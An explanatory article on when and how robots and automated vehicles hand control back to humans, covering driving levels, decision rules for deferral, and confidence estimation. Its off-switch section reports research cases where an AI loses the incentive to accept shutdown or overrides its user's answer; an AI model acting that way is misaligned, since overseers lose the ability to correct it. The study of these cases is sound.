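# When and How a Robot or Automated Vehicle Should Hand Back Control to a Human

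## What does it mean for a machine to hand back control?

Robots and automated vehicles do part of their work with no human at the controls, under conditions their makers prepared them for. Eventually they meet conditions they were not prepared for. A *handover* is the transfer of control from the machine to a human when this happens, and a *resumption* is the transfer back. Roboticists, machine-learning researchers, vehicle regulators and psychologists who study drivers all work on when and how a handover should happen. An *agent* is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them with some autonomy, so the term covers both robots and automated vehicles.

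Suppose someone tells a household robot to "place the bowl in the microwave". Two bowls stand on the counter, one plastic and one metal, and heating the metal one could damage the oven or start a fire. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to present a robot that asks a person which step to take. A language model lists possible next steps and scores each one, and a statistical filter removes those with low scores. If more than one step remains, the robot asks a person to choose. The person picks the plastic bowl, and the robot lifts it.

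The field's standard vocabulary, ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), describes a car that drives itself through motorway traffic jams until it comes upon a crash scene it cannot handle. The car signals to the person in the driver's seat, who takes the wheel and steers around the scene. Unlike the machine in the previous example, which also needed help, the car gives up control.

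### Four responses near the limit

An agent near its limit can continue more cautiously, stop, ask a question while keeping control, or hand over control. It often combines these responses. In another ISO and SAE example, a car loses one of its radar sensors and can no longer reliably detect objects in its path. It asks the human to take over and keeps driving for several seconds while slowing down, so that the human has time to do so in an orderly way.

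A robot arm above a table can often freeze, but a car in moving traffic has to find somewhere to stop. The standard term for the result is a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. If nobody takes over, the vehicle gets there on its own by performing a *minimal risk manoeuvre*. A vehicle that halts in its own lane with traffic coming up behind it has reached a minimal risk condition, and so has a better equipped one that switches on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and calls for help.

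Asking about the bowls is an example of *deferral*, which means leaving a decision to a human or another expert. Deferral is broader than handover because the agent can defer a single choice and keep control of everything else.

Researchers list different responses depending on when their agent has to choose. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, built a gate that examines each instruction before the robot moves and then executes it, asks about it or refuses it. A clear instruction goes ahead, but "Put a bolt in tray 1" prompts a question if the workcell stocks three types of bolt. The gate should refuse an instruction that requires a tool the robot does not have, violates a safety rule or exceeds the speaker's authority. Because the choice comes before any movement, refusing means the robot does not start, and handover is not among the options. Mistakes in this choice vary greatly in severity since,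 as Derner points out, executing an unsafe instruction can injure someone, whereas an unnecessary question only takes up an operator's time.

### Three reasons for needing help

The useful response depends on what has gone wrong. The instruction may be ambiguous, the agent may lack the skill, or the equipment may have failed.

Ambiguity is the easiest of these to repair, because anyone who knows what was meant can resolve it in a few words. Clarifying the instruction does not help a robot that cannot fit a block into a tight hole. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a system that distinguishes the two situations. The robot's *policy*, the learned or programmed rule that maps what it observes to what it does, proposes several possible movements. A learned simulator predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model (a network that handles both images and text)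 then describes these outcomes in words and selects those that fit the instruction, with "none of the above" always included as an option. If several outcomes remain plausible, the robot asks something like "Did you want it on the left or right?" If only "none of the above" remains, it requests a physical intervention, and the human's corrections are later used to improve the policy.

Yuan and colleagues criticise on this point the earlier robot that asked about bowls. Its design relies on the assumption that the arm can carry out whichever step the person picks, so the robot can get help only by asking a question. That assumption is reasonable for moving bowls around a counter, but poor for most of what people would like robots to do.

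Equipment failure is different from reaching a design limit. ISO and SAE define a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the automation from reliably doing a job it would otherwise do. They exclude temporary lapses in driver-assistance features that result from design limits. For example, a lane-keeping feature has failed if its camera breaks, but not if it loses the lane because it was never able to read worn markings.

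The kind of failure also determines what a human can still do. If only the automated driving system has failed, the person can take over and finish the journey. If the vehicle is too damaged to continue, the person can only bring it to a safe stop. After a complete loss of power, the driving software may be unable to stop the vehicle safely, and handing over to a person won't help if the controls no longer work. For this case, the standard provides for a separate vehicle function that brings the vehicle to a controlled halt in its path.

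### Who takes over

A machine may hand over to a driver in the seat, a supervisor watching it, a teammate in the same room or a remote worker. A driver has the controls within reach but perhaps only seconds to use them. A teammate can answer a question or help with the task, but has to interrupt their own work to do so. A remote worker depends on a network connection and on what the cameras show. Much of remote workers' job is *remote assistance*, which means giving advice or permission without steering. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists terms for remote support among the additions in that year's revision.

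In a *human-gated* arrangement, the supervisor decides when control should change hands, and in a *robot-gated* one, the robot does. Crockett, Ruvane and colleagues compared the two in *Effective Human-in-the-loop Control Handover via Confidence-Aware Autonomy*, using a simulated four-legged robot that had to find a tennis ball in a maze. They cut the robot's training short so that it would sometimes make mistakes. Each participant supervised the robot on one screen while playing a card-matching game on another. In the human-gated rounds, participants took over whenever they saw fit. In the robot-gated rounds, when the robot reached one of the 15% of situations in which its confidence was lowest, an alarm sounded and the robot waited for a command.

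The robot found an average of 24.0 balls per two-minute round when it used an alarm to ask for help, and 19.3 when the human had to notice the trouble. Card game scores were also slightly higher with the alarm, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. People's behavior without the alarm explains much of this. Some kept checking on the robot and did worse at cards, while others concentrated on the cards and left the robot stuck for longer. With only seven participants and a toy maze, the study is weak evidence that robot-gated control is better in general, but it does show that the robot and the card game competed for people's attention.

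Older work on teleoperation, the control of robots from a distance, places handover among several ways of dividing labour between human and machine. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues trace three of these ways back to early research on space robots and other remote machines. In supervisory control, the human sets goals and the machine works out the movements. In shared control, the machine blends its own commands with the human's. In traded control, human and machine take turns, and a handover is the switch between turns. Of the 195 robotics papers from 2020 to 2024 that Hagenow and colleagues classified, only 12 used traded control.

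### Operational design domains and driving levels

For vehicles, engineers write down many of the limits in advance. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions (roads, speeds, weather, tasks) that a system is designed for. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* describes it as when and where a feature "is specifically designed to function". One feature might work only in dense motorway traffic, another only within a mapped city centre. A feature can reach the edge of its domain without driving becoming hard, as a traffic-jam feature does when the jam clears.

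The domain also differs from *competence*, the probability that the agent completes the present task acceptably from its present situation. Competence changes from moment to moment and can be low even when the agent is well inside the domain. The vehicle may also misjudge whether it is inside. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers this case for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. If a car only appears to have left its domain, for instance because its positioning was briefly inaccurate, it may continue the trip as soon as it has confirmed that it is still inside, but a car that detects damage to itself must go straight to a minimal risk condition.

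The SAE levels of driving automation, which run from 0 to 5, are easiest to understand by asking who must respond when the system reaches its limit. The levels that matter for handover are 2, 3 and 4.

| Level | Who must respond at the limit | What that leaves the human free to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (partial automation) | The driver, with or without a warning | Nothing but driving: the driver supervises throughout |
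| 3 (conditional automation) | A person on standby, usually after a request from the system | Other activities, while staying ready to take over |
| 4 (high automation) | The system itself | Anything a passenger may do; the vehicle may also be empty |

At Level 2 the car may steer, brake and accelerate, but the human is still the driver. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets international rules for such systems, keeps the driver responsible at all times and acknowledges that the system may fail to recognise some conditions it cannot handle. A Level 2 car therefore has no responsibility to hand back.

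Handover in the strict sense belongs to Level 3. The system does all the driving within its domain, and when it reaches a limit it issues a *takeover request*, the signal that the driver must resume driving. It must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards. BSI's *Fallback user* (2023), an entry in a British vocabulary for automated vehicles, defines the person on standby as someone able to operate the vehicle and to step in within a time that suits whatever else they are allowed to be doing. The standard also expects this person to react to problems they can feel without being alerted, such as a tyre bursting at speed.

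The line between Levels 3 and 4 causes the most confusion, and the 2021 revision was partly meant to clarify it. A Level 3 car may be able to pull over by itself when an empty shoulder is available, but it is still Level 3 because it cannot guarantee a safe stop in every case. A Level 4 vehicle must be able to stop safely without human help. It may still invite a passenger to drive, for example to continue beyond the edge of its domain, though its makers may rule this out if they think a human taking the wheel would raise the risk of a crash. Newly Possible explains that a person might have to drive "if prompted" in order to maintain safety at Level 3, and in order to reach the destination at Level 4.

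Regulators now make the same distinction between automated vehicles. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). SAE International's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), an April proposal on how to interpret the rules, distinguishes features that may rely on a standby human from features that may not. Under the proposal, both must aim to stop in a safe place after leaving their operating domain.

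All these levels are defined by who is supposed to respond, regardless of who actually does, so a driver who ignores the road still counts as the driver.

### Limits the agent does not detect

An agent often can't detect that it has reached a limit, though everything so far assumes it can. A policy produces an action for any observation, even an unfamiliar one, and the action itself doesn't show whether it is a guess. To get a warning, engineers need a separate estimate of competence, usually called *confidence*. The estimate is useful if it has good *calibration*, meaning that stated confidence matches actual success. For example, about 80% of the tasks rated 80% likely to succeed should succeed.

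An uncalibrated system can approve the errors it is meant to catch. Before calibration, the vision-language model in Yuan and colleagues' experiments sometimes chose a movement even when every option was bad. *CLARA* (2026), a study of vague commands, similarly found that large vision-language models without specific guidance overestimated how well they understood what the person wanted, although its tests judged visual results and did not yet involve working robots.

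An agent that is well calibrated in the laboratory can also become poorly calibrated in use. The usual cause is *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations an agent meets in use and those in its training or calibration data. Derner cites earlier work in which corrections fitted in one setting made calibration worse in about a third of transfers to another. This is a problem for a warning signal because warnings are most needed in unfamiliar situations.

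The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating a possible failure of this kind on public roads. In October 2024 it began examining how Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which a human driver has to supervise, copes with reduced visibility. By March 2026 NHTSA (2026) had escalated the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. The suspected fault is in the part of the software that should recognise when poor visibility has degraded the system and warn the driver. The file lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In a July 2 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency still described a "potential failure".

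The letter refers to two different requirements, detecting the problem and alerting the driver "with sufficient time to respond". A handover succeeds only if the agent detects its limit and alerts the human early enough, and the human is able to act.

An agent can fail to ask for help when it needs it (a *missed request*) or ask when it doesn't (a *needless request*). In simulations of the maze robot, the best of the four confidence measures that Crockett and colleagues tried triggered a request for 82.7% of the wrong actions, missing about one in six. It also triggered a request for roughly 9% of the right actions. Lowering the threshold for asking would reduce missed requests but increase needless ones.

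Whether a takeover request comes early enough depends on two durations. The *time budget* runs from the request until the system can no longer handle the situation. The *takeover time* runs from the request until the human's first effective control action. If the takeover time is longer than the time budget, there is a period when nobody is in control.

The hardest thing for a machine to establish is whether the human can act. Under UN Regulation No 171, a Level 2 car must check that the driver has hands on the wheel, eyes on the road, or both. UNECE concedes that this monitoring detects physical signs and cannot directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged. The regulation also identifies over-reliance as a risk that grows as the system improves, because drivers trust a better system more and watch less closely.

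## When is handing over better than carrying on?

An agent should hand over when doing so has a lower expected loss than carrying on or stopping. An option's *expected loss* is the sum of the losses from its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Knowing what to include is hard. An agent that considers only its own chance of failing will pass some cases to a human who does worse, and will send some requests that nobody can answer in time.

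### Chow's rule

The oldest version of the calculation, which leaves out the human, dates from 1970, when the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) treats Chow's paper as the starting point for later work on abstaining with a penalty.

Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer carries none, and declining carries a fixed penalty $c$. If the system's best answer is right with probability $m$, giving that answer has an expected penalty of $1-m$. The system should decline whenever $1-m$ is greater than $c$.

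For a yes-or-no question with $c = 0.2$, the system should answer yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, no if it is below 0.2, and decline in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability often doesn't matter, because 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to a yes. A robot likewise needs an accurate estimate of its competence mainly near the threshold.

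A robot or car should stop when the expected loss from carrying on is greater than the loss from stopping. This happens when $pF > S$, or $p > S/F$, where $p is the probability that it fails if it carries on, $F$ is the loss from a failure and $S$ is the loss from stopping. If $F$ is 100 and $S$ is 10, it should stop once it is more than 10% likely to fail. The units are arbitrary because only the ratio matters.

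A fixed penalty for stopping is unrealistic, since stopping in a tunnel is much worse than stopping in an empty car park. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a penalty that varies from case to case, without changing the form of the rule.

Wrong probability estimates do more damage. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the estimates are wrong. An agent that puts its chance of failure at 4% when the true figure is 12% will carry on even though the true risk is above the 10% threshold, and nothing in the rule will reveal the mistake.

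### Comparing the agent with the human

Chow's rule puts a fixed price on declining, but a human who takes over can fail too. Let $h$ be the probability that the human fails on this case and $a$ the cost of asking. Handing over then costs $hF + a$, and it beats carrying on when

$$pF > hF + a, \quad\text{or}\quad p - h > a/F.$$

The agent should therefore look at the difference between the two failure rates. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe the same structure in research on learning to defer (training a system to pass some decisions to an expert). The human's part of the loss can be above zero even when the human answers correctly, because asking itself adds to the loss.

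Suppose a failure does 100 units of harm, asking a human to take over does 5, and the human fails 2% of the time. Handing over then does 7 units of harm on average, 5 from asking and 2 from the chance that the human fails. An agent with an 8% chance of failing should therefore hand over, but one with a 6% chance should carry on, even though the human would fail only a third as often.

An agent may also be right to keep a case it handles badly. Low confidence is a reason to look for alternatives, and handing over to a human is only one of them. For example, suppose a vehicle is 30% likely to fail, and a remote worker who sees the road through a rain-streaked camera is 35% likely to fail. The expected loss is 30 if the vehicle carries on and 40 if it hands over. If stopping has an expected loss of 10, the vehicle should stop. If it is halfway across a railway crossing and stopping has an expected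 loss of 50, carrying on is the least bad option.

The estimate of how well the human would drive has to fit the current situation. A driver's good average record comes mostly from easy roads, and fog that obscures a camera's view also makes it harder for a person to see.

A handover also takes up the human's time for as long as it lasts. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) built a set of simulated tasks in which an agent decides at every step whether it or an expert acts. Each step of expert control reduces the agent's score, so the agent also has to work out when to take control back. At the largest penalty they set, an agent that hands over the entire task scores about zero. The agent has to learn when to switch control without access to the expert or to the unfamiliar tasks it will face in the test.

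Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods across 19 environments. No method was consistently best, and the rules these methods found performed much worse than the best possible ones. To apply the inequality above, an agent in an unfamiliar situation has to guess both $p$ and $h$.

### Adding time

So far the human has been ready the moment the agent asks. A driver who is reading may not be. Let $q$ be the probability that the human is ready in time, and suppose that the agent stops if nobody responds. Asking then costs

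$$a + q\,hF + (1-q)\,S.$$

As before, the agent fails with probability 0.08 and a ready human fails with probability 0.02. The penalties are still 100 for a failure, 5 for asking and 10 for stopping.

| Option | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.08 × 100 | 8 |
| Stop at once | | 10 |
| Ask a human who is certain to be ready | 5 + 0.02 × 100 | 7 |
| Ask a human who is ready with probability 0.95 | 5 + 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 10 | 7.4 |
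| Ask a human who is ready with probability 0.7 | 5 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 | 9.4 |

A late request can be worse than none. When the human is only 70% likely to be ready, asking has a higher expected penalty than carrying on, even though the human is a quarter as likely as the agent to fail once in control. An unanswered request adds a penalty of 5 for the interruption and 10 for the stop. If the agent carried on after an unanswered request instead of stopping, the expected penalty for asking would be 8.8, still higher than for carrying on without asking.

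The break-even readiness is 87.5%, but it depends heavily on the penalty for stopping. If that penalty is 30 instead of 10, the human must be ready more than 96% of the time before asking is worthwhile. A vehicle with nowhere good to stop therefore needs a more dependable human or has to ask earlier. With a stopping penalty of 10 and a readiness below 62.5%, asking is worse than stopping at once, so the agent should never ask, however likely it is to fail. It should carry on while its failure probability is below 10% and stop when it is above. In practice, readiness $q$ depends on how long drivers take to respond, which researchers have measured.

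If a system asks for help earlier, more people will be ready to take over, but some problems would have resolved without them. In *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) decide when to defer by comparing deferring now with deferring one step later. In their example, a treatment program recommends that a patient stay on pills, while a clinician would switch to an injection. At each step, the system estimates the patient's long-term outcome if it acts now, allowing for the chance that it defers later. It defers now if acting is sufficiently likely to turn out worse than deferring, after subtracting a penalty for the clinician's time from the value of deferring. The system must balance the risk of irreversible harm from deferring too late against the burden on the clinician from deferring too early.

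Joshi and colleagues assume that the clinician acts in the same step in which the system defers. A driver may not, so waiting has an additional cost. Suppose that the human is 95% likely to be ready if the car asks now and 70% likely if it asks one step later. Asking now costs 7.4. If there is a one in four chance that the trouble clears first, waiting and then asking only if necessary costs 0.75 × 9.4, or 7.05, which is slightly better. If the chance is one in five, waiting costs 7.52 and the car should ask now. (This assumes that the wait itself does no harm.)

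### Harm that nobody can undo

Some losses cannot be offset by any number of small gains, although adding up expected losses implies that they can. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that a self-driving car cannot compensate for a crash by driving superbly later. They call an irreparable error a *catastrophe*. Nearly all of learning theory assumes that catastrophes cannot happen, so the agent can try everything and see what works.

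An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), dropped that assumption. It studies an agent that meets a new situation in every round and either acts or asks a *mentor*, who shows what they would do. The payoff for a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in it. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without a catastrophe.

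The agent never observes these probabilities, much as a driver who gets home safely does not find out how risky the trip was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. The goal is for its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's as the number of rounds $T$ grows, while the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor falls towards zero.

An agent can learn about a new situation from old ones only if they are related. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume *local generalization*, meaning that an action the mentor chose in a similar situation is almost as safe in this one. Formally, if the agent in situation $x$ uses the mentor's action from situation $x'$, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most $L\lVert x - x'\rVert$, a constant times the distance between the two situations.

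This is not enough by itself. They prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks in a vanishing share of rounds becomes nearly certain to cause a catastrophe as $T$ grows, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action that reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks too rarely leaves most sections unexplored and has to guess there. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the combined risk of many wrong guesses approaches certainty.

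The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known family that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable. (Technically, the family must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension together with situations that are not too concentrated. Both dimensions measure the complexity of a family of rules.) The algorithm weighs the candidate policies by how well they have matched the mentor, and follows one of them. It occasionally asks the mentor for help at random, and uses the answers to update the weights. It also asks before taking an action if the current situation is too different from every recorded situation in which the mentor chose that action. The weighting keeps mistakes rare, and the familiarity check limits the harm from each one.

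If $n$ numbers describe a situation (an arm with seven joints needs seven just for its pose), the bound on the gap between agent and mentor shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the bound on the number of questions grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, ignoring constants and slower-growing factors. With $n = 1$ and $T$ = one million rounds, these expressions come to 0.01 and 100,000. With $n = 10$ they come to about 0.52 and 720,000, so the agent might be asking most of the time and still have a poor guarantee.

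The 2025 paper extends the result to agents whose actions change what they meet next, who never get a reset, and who must do the task well in addition to avoiding disaster. The agent still approaches the mentor's performance while asking less and less often. Plaut and colleagues state plainly that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and several of its assumptions fail for a physical robot:

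- The agent must measure perfectly how similar two situations are. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build.
- The agent must observe everything relevant. A car's cameras cannot see ice under snow or a child behind a van.
- Similar situations must have similar risks. Plaut and colleagues discuss spots on an X-ray, where 3 mm and 3.1 mm would normally count as similar. If the danger jumps at 3 mm, the agent needs a description of the situation that separates the two. Robots meet such jumps whenever a grip starts to slip.
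- The mentor answers within the round, before anything else happens. A car at 100 km/h covers about 83 metres in three seconds, so the model leaves out the readiness problem entirely.

The guarantee is also limited by the quality of the mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor for it is almost always safe.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no mentor and can either follow a policy that works well in familiar situations or abstain. Following the policy can earn at most 1 but lose any amount, while abstaining always earns 0. They show that an agent that starts by trying its policy in every situation can have an infinite expected loss, but an agent learns nothing by abstaining. If every situation is far from familiar, the agent has no safe way to learn and should abstain every time. Their algorithm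 follows the policy only in a trusted region around the familiar cases, and only where the evidence so far does not show that doing so is harmful.

Their result depends on abstaining being always safe, and for a car in moving traffic it is not.

### The off-switch game

Everything above assumes that the agent knows what would count as a failure. It may not, as when the household robot did not know which of two bowls the person meant. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an agent that is unsure what people want gains by deferring to them.

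A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it does not know $U$, which may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. A human who knows $U$ and chooses well allows the action only if $U$ is at least 0, so waiting yields $U$ when $U$ is positive and 0 otherwise. On average, waiting is therefore worth at least as much as the better of acting and switching off, and it is worth more if the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative.

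In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice says yes with probability 0.6, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If Rob instead expects a value between −10 and 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so asking is only slightly better.

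This leaves little room for human error. Neth supposes that the answer Rob hears is sometimes the opposite of what Alice prefers, perhaps because he mishears her or because she is fooling herself. In the second case, Rob does better to book without asking once the error rate reaches about 1.2%. By the same arithmetic, the less certain Rob of the first case should keep asking until it reaches about 31%.

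Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the general trade-off for a robot whose belief about $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human lets the action proceed, so $\pi'(U)$ measures how closely the human's permission tracks the action's value. $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting helps when the robot is very unsure and the human's choices are informative, but not when the robot has good reason for confidence and the human overrules it more or less at random. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*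 (2017) extends the calculation to any pattern of robot belief and human error, and finds that the best choice depends on only five statistics.

Critics have also questioned the other conditions. One is that giving feedback places no burden on the human, but a handover demands the driver's attention. Another is that the robot has a sound model of what people might want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases in which a programmer's error in that model removes the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can always do better than one that follows orders literally. That advantage shrinks if the robot misunderstands what people care about, so the paper suggests erring on the side of obedience.

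The human must also know enough to judge. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the assistant knows whether the code suits the old or the new version of the operating system, and only the human knows which version is running. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly, but new code on the old system crashes the computer. If the assistant always waits for permission, the average payoff is at most 1. If it runs old code immediately and waits only with new code, the average is 1.75. Giving the human more information does not reliably fix this, and in some of the paper's examples it makes the best assistant defer less.

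Neth's most general objection is that deferring differs from learning. An agent that asks and remains free to choose can only gain from the answer, but an agent that defers has to accept it. With an error rate of 2%, the confident Rob would be willing to hear Alice's answer but would then book the hotel regardless. Whether an agent defers therefore depends on its initial beliefs about people, which may be as hard to get right as the goals themselves. I think this objection is more damaging to attempts to prove that the agent will always defer than to the everyday advice that a robot should ask when it is unsure what someone wants.

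### Doubt about goals and doubt about skill

In the off-switch game, the robot's action happens as announced once the human allows it. But a robot that doubts its own skill, like the one fitting a block into a tight hole, may still fail even with permission.

Asking permission helps with questions of skill only if the person can judge the robot's chances of success better than the robot can. In a related result, Garber and colleagues prove that one side can decide alone if it already has all the relevant information the other side has. A person usually knows more about what they want, while the robot's force sensors may give it better information about whether its grip is slipping. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knew a person's preferences exactly might lack a key fact and choose an action that the person knows would be disastrous.

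A robot that is unsure what the person wants should therefore ask, if the answer is reliable and easy enough to get. If it is unsure whether it can do the task, it should compare its failure rate with the human's, taking into account the chance that the human will be ready in time. A robot that combines both doubts into a single confidence score of 60% can't tell whether to ask which bowl the person meant or hand over control of the arm.

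## How can an agent tell that it is near the limit of its competence?

The rules for handing over control all depend on $p$, the probability that the agent will fail if it continues, which it has to estimate from what it can measure about itself. Much recent work on such estimates concerns *vision-language-action models*, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *SAFE* (2025), which presents a failure detector for these models, reports that they succeed in 80–90% of attempts at tasks from their training but only 30–60% of attempts at new ones. Most of the tests use robot arms moving household objects in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark.

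### Calibration and discrimination

To measure calibration, researchers group attempts with similar confidence scores and compare each group's average score with the share that succeeded. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert \bar f_k - \bar y_k \rvert$$

Here group $k$ contains $n_k$ of the $N$ attempts, with average confidence $\bar f_k$ and success rate $\bar y_k$.

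Suppose a robot gives 100 attempts a 0.9 chance of success, and 70 succeed. It gives another 100 a 0.6 chance, and 60 succeed. The gap between the predicted and actual success rates is 0.2 in the first group and zero in the second. Each group contains half the attempts, so the expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

Now suppose the robot rates all 200 attempts at 0.65. Since 130 of them succeed, this score is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for choosing when to ask because the robot would ask either every time or never. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues make the same point about any forecast that always equals the average success rate in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026).

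A useful confidence score should also have *discrimination*, meaning that it ranks attempts that will fail below attempts that will succeed. The usual measure is *ROC-AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The constant score of 0.65 has an ROC-AUC of 0.5, and the robot's original scores reach only about 0.55 because 30 of the 70 failures had a score of 0.9.

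The *Brier score* reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. The original ratings have a Brier score of 0.245 and the constant has 0.2275, so the useless forecast has the better score. Changing the 0.9 ratings to 0.7 lowers the first figure to 0.225. Standard recalibration makes this kind of correction by fitting a curve from old ratings to observed success rates. If the curve always rises, the ranking stays the same, so recalibration cannot help a robot whose failures and successes get similar ratings.

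### Probabilities of the next movement

Some models, including OpenVLA and $\pi_0$-FAST, produce movements as *tokens*, entries from a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model produces words. The network assigns a probability to every possible token and usually picks the most likely one. A low probability for the chosen token suggests that the policy is uncertain about which movement to make, as does high *entropy*, which means that the probability is spread over many tokens. Both measures require little extra computation because the network already calculates the probabilities.

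Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, averaged the probabilities of the chosen tokens before the robot's first movement and compared this average with how often the robot succeeded. They tested four models, with 500 simulated attempts in each set of tasks. OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to have lower calibration error on the sets where they succeeded more often. The pattern was weaker for the other two models, which use more compressed codes for movement.

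OpenVLA's confidence also depended on the wording of the instruction. When Zollo and Zemel averaged the confidence over 20 rephrasings, while the robot still acted on the original instruction, calibration error fell by up to about 40%. They also found that the model was systematically overconfident or underconfident in different parts of a movement, and proposed recalibrating each part separately.

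The main weakness of these probabilities is that they describe the next movement instead of the outcome. Zollo and Zemel observed that a policy can stay confident about each movement after an irreversible failure. A policy can also be uncertain when its choice makes no difference to the task. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues imagine a policy that imitates people who open and close an empty gripper at random. It would be very uncertain about its gripper commands whenever the gripper is empty.

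### Disagreement

Engineers can train several networks, called an *ensemble*, and measure how much their outputs differ. If the policy includes some randomness, they can instead draw several movements from the same network and compare them. This avoids training more large networks but adds time to every step. In *SAFE*'s tests, drawing ten samples instead of one made $\pi_0$ (a widely used model that does not produce tokens) 1.52 times slower and $\pi_0$-FAST 2.21 times slower.

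Another check takes less computation and works when a policy plans a short run of movements and makes a new plan before finishing the old one. The two plans should agree where they overlap, so a mismatch may mean the policy is near its limit. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines this check with a test for unusual activity inside the network, and needs no examples of failure.

Disagreement among an agent's samples or networks can be harmless if there are two good ways around an obstacle, and they can also agree on a mistake. After a missed grasp, every sample may have the robot move to the shelf as if it were holding the object. Networks trained on the same demonstrations may share the same gaps in what they learned.

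A robot can also use its samples to choose a better movement. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) drew ten candidate plans from $\pi_0$ at each step. A second model predicted how far each candidate was from what an expert demonstrator would have done, and the robot executed the one predicted to be closest. This raised its success rate on a set of object-moving tasks from 56% to 73%. Choosing a candidate at random gave 57%, and averaging the candidates gave 66%. The robot could therefore avoid some failures without asking a human for help.

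### Distance from familiar situations

Lyu and colleagues' system also monitors how unusual the current situation is. It takes the network's internal state $z$, a long list of numbers computed just before the movement, and compares it with states recorded during normal operation. If those have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the distance is

$$\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}.$$

The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far the robot's current state is from normal states, giving more weight to deviations in directions where normal states vary little. The robot can pause when this distance exceeds a threshold.

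In 600 simulated runs of $\pi_0$ on the object-moving tasks, this distance separated failures from successes with an ROC-AUC of 0.922. Combining it with the predicted deviation from expert movements raised the ROC-AUC to 0.937. In 240 runs on a real arm, the distance alone reached 0.912. Lyu and colleagues also ran trials at the edge of the arm's workspace. Monitoring reduced the number that ended in a protective stop from all 20 to four, and the system halted the other 16 before the arm reached the danger area. These trials tested only one arm and one kind of failure, which the researchers produced deliberately.

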